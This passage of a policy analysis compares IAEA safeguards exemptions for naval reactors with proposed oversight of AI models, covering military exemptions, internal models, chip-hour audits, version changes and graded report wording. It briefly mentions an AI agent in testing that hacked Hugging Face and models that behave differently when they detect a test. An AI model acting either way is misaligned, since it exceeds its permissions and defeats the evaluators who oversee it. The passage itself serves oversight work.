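2. The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which the procedures apply.
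3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material.
4. Ordinary safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to another nuclear activity.

The arrangement may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of such activity". The IAEA therefore cannot veto the submarine or demand its secrets.

Negotiating these procedures has taken years. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks, according to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024), and a working paper by Brazil (2022) dates its first proposal to May 2022. By November 2025 the two sides had accelerated their technical discussions, and the IAEA was regularly checking design information, according to *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025). In May 2026 Brazil described regular consultations and visits by senior IAEA and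 ABACC officials but did not report a finished arrangement. The European Union's statement that June likewise mentioned only continuing consultations with states planning such programmes.

The agreement openly permits the exemption and sets terms for it, so InDepthNews' *Nuclear Submarines and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* describes the law unfairly when it calls the exemption a "loophole". But the exemption does create a problem for inspectors. A reactor uses up some of its uranium-235, so the fuel that comes back will contain less of it than the fuel that went in. To calculate how much should be left, inspectors need to know how hard the reactor ran, which a navy will want to keep secret. The negotiators have to find a check that satisfies the IAEA without revealing how the submarine operates.

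### Military AI systems

The draft founding agreement for a regional AI body also has a military exemption, which lets a member exclude systems it uses only for defence. Three features of Article 13 would improve this exemption. The member should declare that it is using the exemption, state when the exemption starts and ends, and accept ordinary testing as soon as the system has a civilian use. Some governments will consider even the number of exempt systems secret, but they could at least let the body publish that the member has used the exemption and that the body has tested none of the exempt systems.

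Because the exemption covers particular uses and not whole models, evaluators can still test a hospital's copy of a model that the army also uses. Their results would be weak evidence about the army's copy if it has had extra training or has access to different tools, so the report should not imply that the results apply to both copies.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

A powerful model that a company uses internally and never offers for sale is the closest thing in AI to an undeclared plant. Such a model can do harm without reaching a customer. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in the summer was still in testing.

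The draft access agreement would miss a model used only inside the company, because it schedules the evaluators' testing time by counting back from the day a model goes on sale. It needs a clause requiring the developer to list its most capable internal models every six months and either let the body test them or explain why not. The founding agreement covers internal use, but members can enforce it only against companies within their reach.

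A list shows only what the developer chose to declare. To check whether it is complete, evaluators could compare the developer's total computing power with its recorded uses. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year. Its records show 420 million for serving customers, 300 million for declared training and research, and 60 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 96 million unexplained. If its largest declared training run took 80 million, the gap is big enough for another run of that size, and evaluators should ask about it.

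Accounting for a company's chip-hours gives much weaker assurance than accounting for uranium. The company could rent chips elsewhere, record a training run as serving customers, or find a method that needs less computing. Even a complete account of chip-hours would rule out only a very large hidden run on those chips.

### Changed versions and recognised tests

A developer can also change a declared model after the test. Suppose it updates a product at random times, on average once every six weeks. If the body publishes its report 30 days after the test, there is about a 49% chance (e^(−30/42)) that customers are still using the tested version. Twelve weeks after the test, the chance is about 14%. Notice of changes and unannounced hash checks reduce this problem but do not remove it. Every report therefore needs an expiry date and should lapse early if the developer makes a major change.

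A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use, but they cannot rule this out. The body should therefore describe what the model did during testing without promising that it will always behave the same way.

### Graded wording for evaluation reports

The body should agree on standard wording before its first test, so that nobody can negotiate it once a result is known. The findings below are ordered from narrowest to broadest.

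| Finding | Evidence required | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "The Body draws no conclusion." | The reason, such as too little time or access | Everything |
| "The version supplied did not show this capability in these tests." | The version's hash or number, the tools and instructions, the number of attempts, and full logs | Whether better methods would bring the capability out |
| "Two teams tried to bring out this capability in the version supplied and failed." | Access without safeguards, retraining, separate methods for each team, and a check that the tests work | What a more skilled or better-funded attacker could do |
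| "The product in use between these dates was the version tested." | Unannounced hash checks where the model runs, and records of changes to filters and tools | Later changes |
| "No model that the developer declared showed this capability." | A signed list that includes internal models, and tests of every model on it | Models missing from the list |
| "The Body found no sign of an undeclared model with this capability." | Computing and chip records, access to undeclared sites, and protected whistleblowers | Small or well-hidden projects |

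Each finding needs its own evidence. A body could confirm that a hospital uses the tested version of a chatbot without having tried very hard to bring out the chatbot's dangerous abilities. For most models built abroad, a new regional body would probably get no further than the second row, but it could reach the third with open-weight models, which it can test without the developer's permission.

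Evaluators can check that their tests work by running them on a model known to have the capability. If that model fails too, the test is probably faulty, as it was when the International Network's hacking puzzle gave the wrong file name.

Positive findings are easier to word. If a model breaks into a properly isolated test network once, it can do so under those conditions, even if later attempts fail. The body can report this plainly, along with how often it happened.

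A short report on an invented model might read:

> Between 1 and 26 March 2027, the Body tested version 4.1 of this model with its safeguards removed. The model failed in all 300 independent attempts to break into the test network, so its success rate under these conditions is probably below 1%. The Body did not test the developer's internal models or any military version. This finding lapses on 26 September 2027, or earlier if the developer makes a major change.

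### What happens when a report promises too much

People often drop qualifications when they summarise a finding. Brazil's statement in May accurately quoted the IAEA as finding no diversion of "declared nuclear material". A United Nations document on ABACC describes the agency's contribution to safeguards as a way of assuring "exclusively peaceful use" in both countries. That may fairly describe the aim, but a reader could easily mistake it for the broader conclusion, which the IAEA has not drawn.

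A similar mistake about AI could be expensive. Suppose an energy ministry is considering a $5 million upgrade that would protect its power grid from an AI-assisted attack costing $200 million. The upgrade is worth buying if the chance of such an attack is above 2.5%. The evaluators found that the model version they were given did not break into a simulated grid, but the summary says that AI models cannot attack power grids. The minister assumes the risk is zero and cancels the upgrade. If the real chance is 10%, because somebody could use a newer model or steal an internal one, the ministry has saved $5 million and accepted an expected loss of $20 million.

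The risk of a missed danger also grows with the number of reports. If each of 12 clean reports in a year has an independent 5% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that at least one has done so is 46%. A minister who reads the whole set as proof that the region is safe is relying on a 54% chance that none of the reports missed anything.

Some member governments will still press for broader wording, either to help a national champion's exports or to make a purchase they have already made look prudent. The body should write the one-sentence summary itself, list the untested models next to it on the first page, and publicly correct any government or developer that leaves out the limits.

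Too many warnings would also mislead. If the body attached the same long list to every report, ministers would stop reading the warnings and could not tell a hurried test from a thorough one. The body should name the two or three gaps that could change a decision. For a welfare chatbot, these might be an expected software update and a dialect that nobody tested. An annex could note that the developer's secret research models were not tested.
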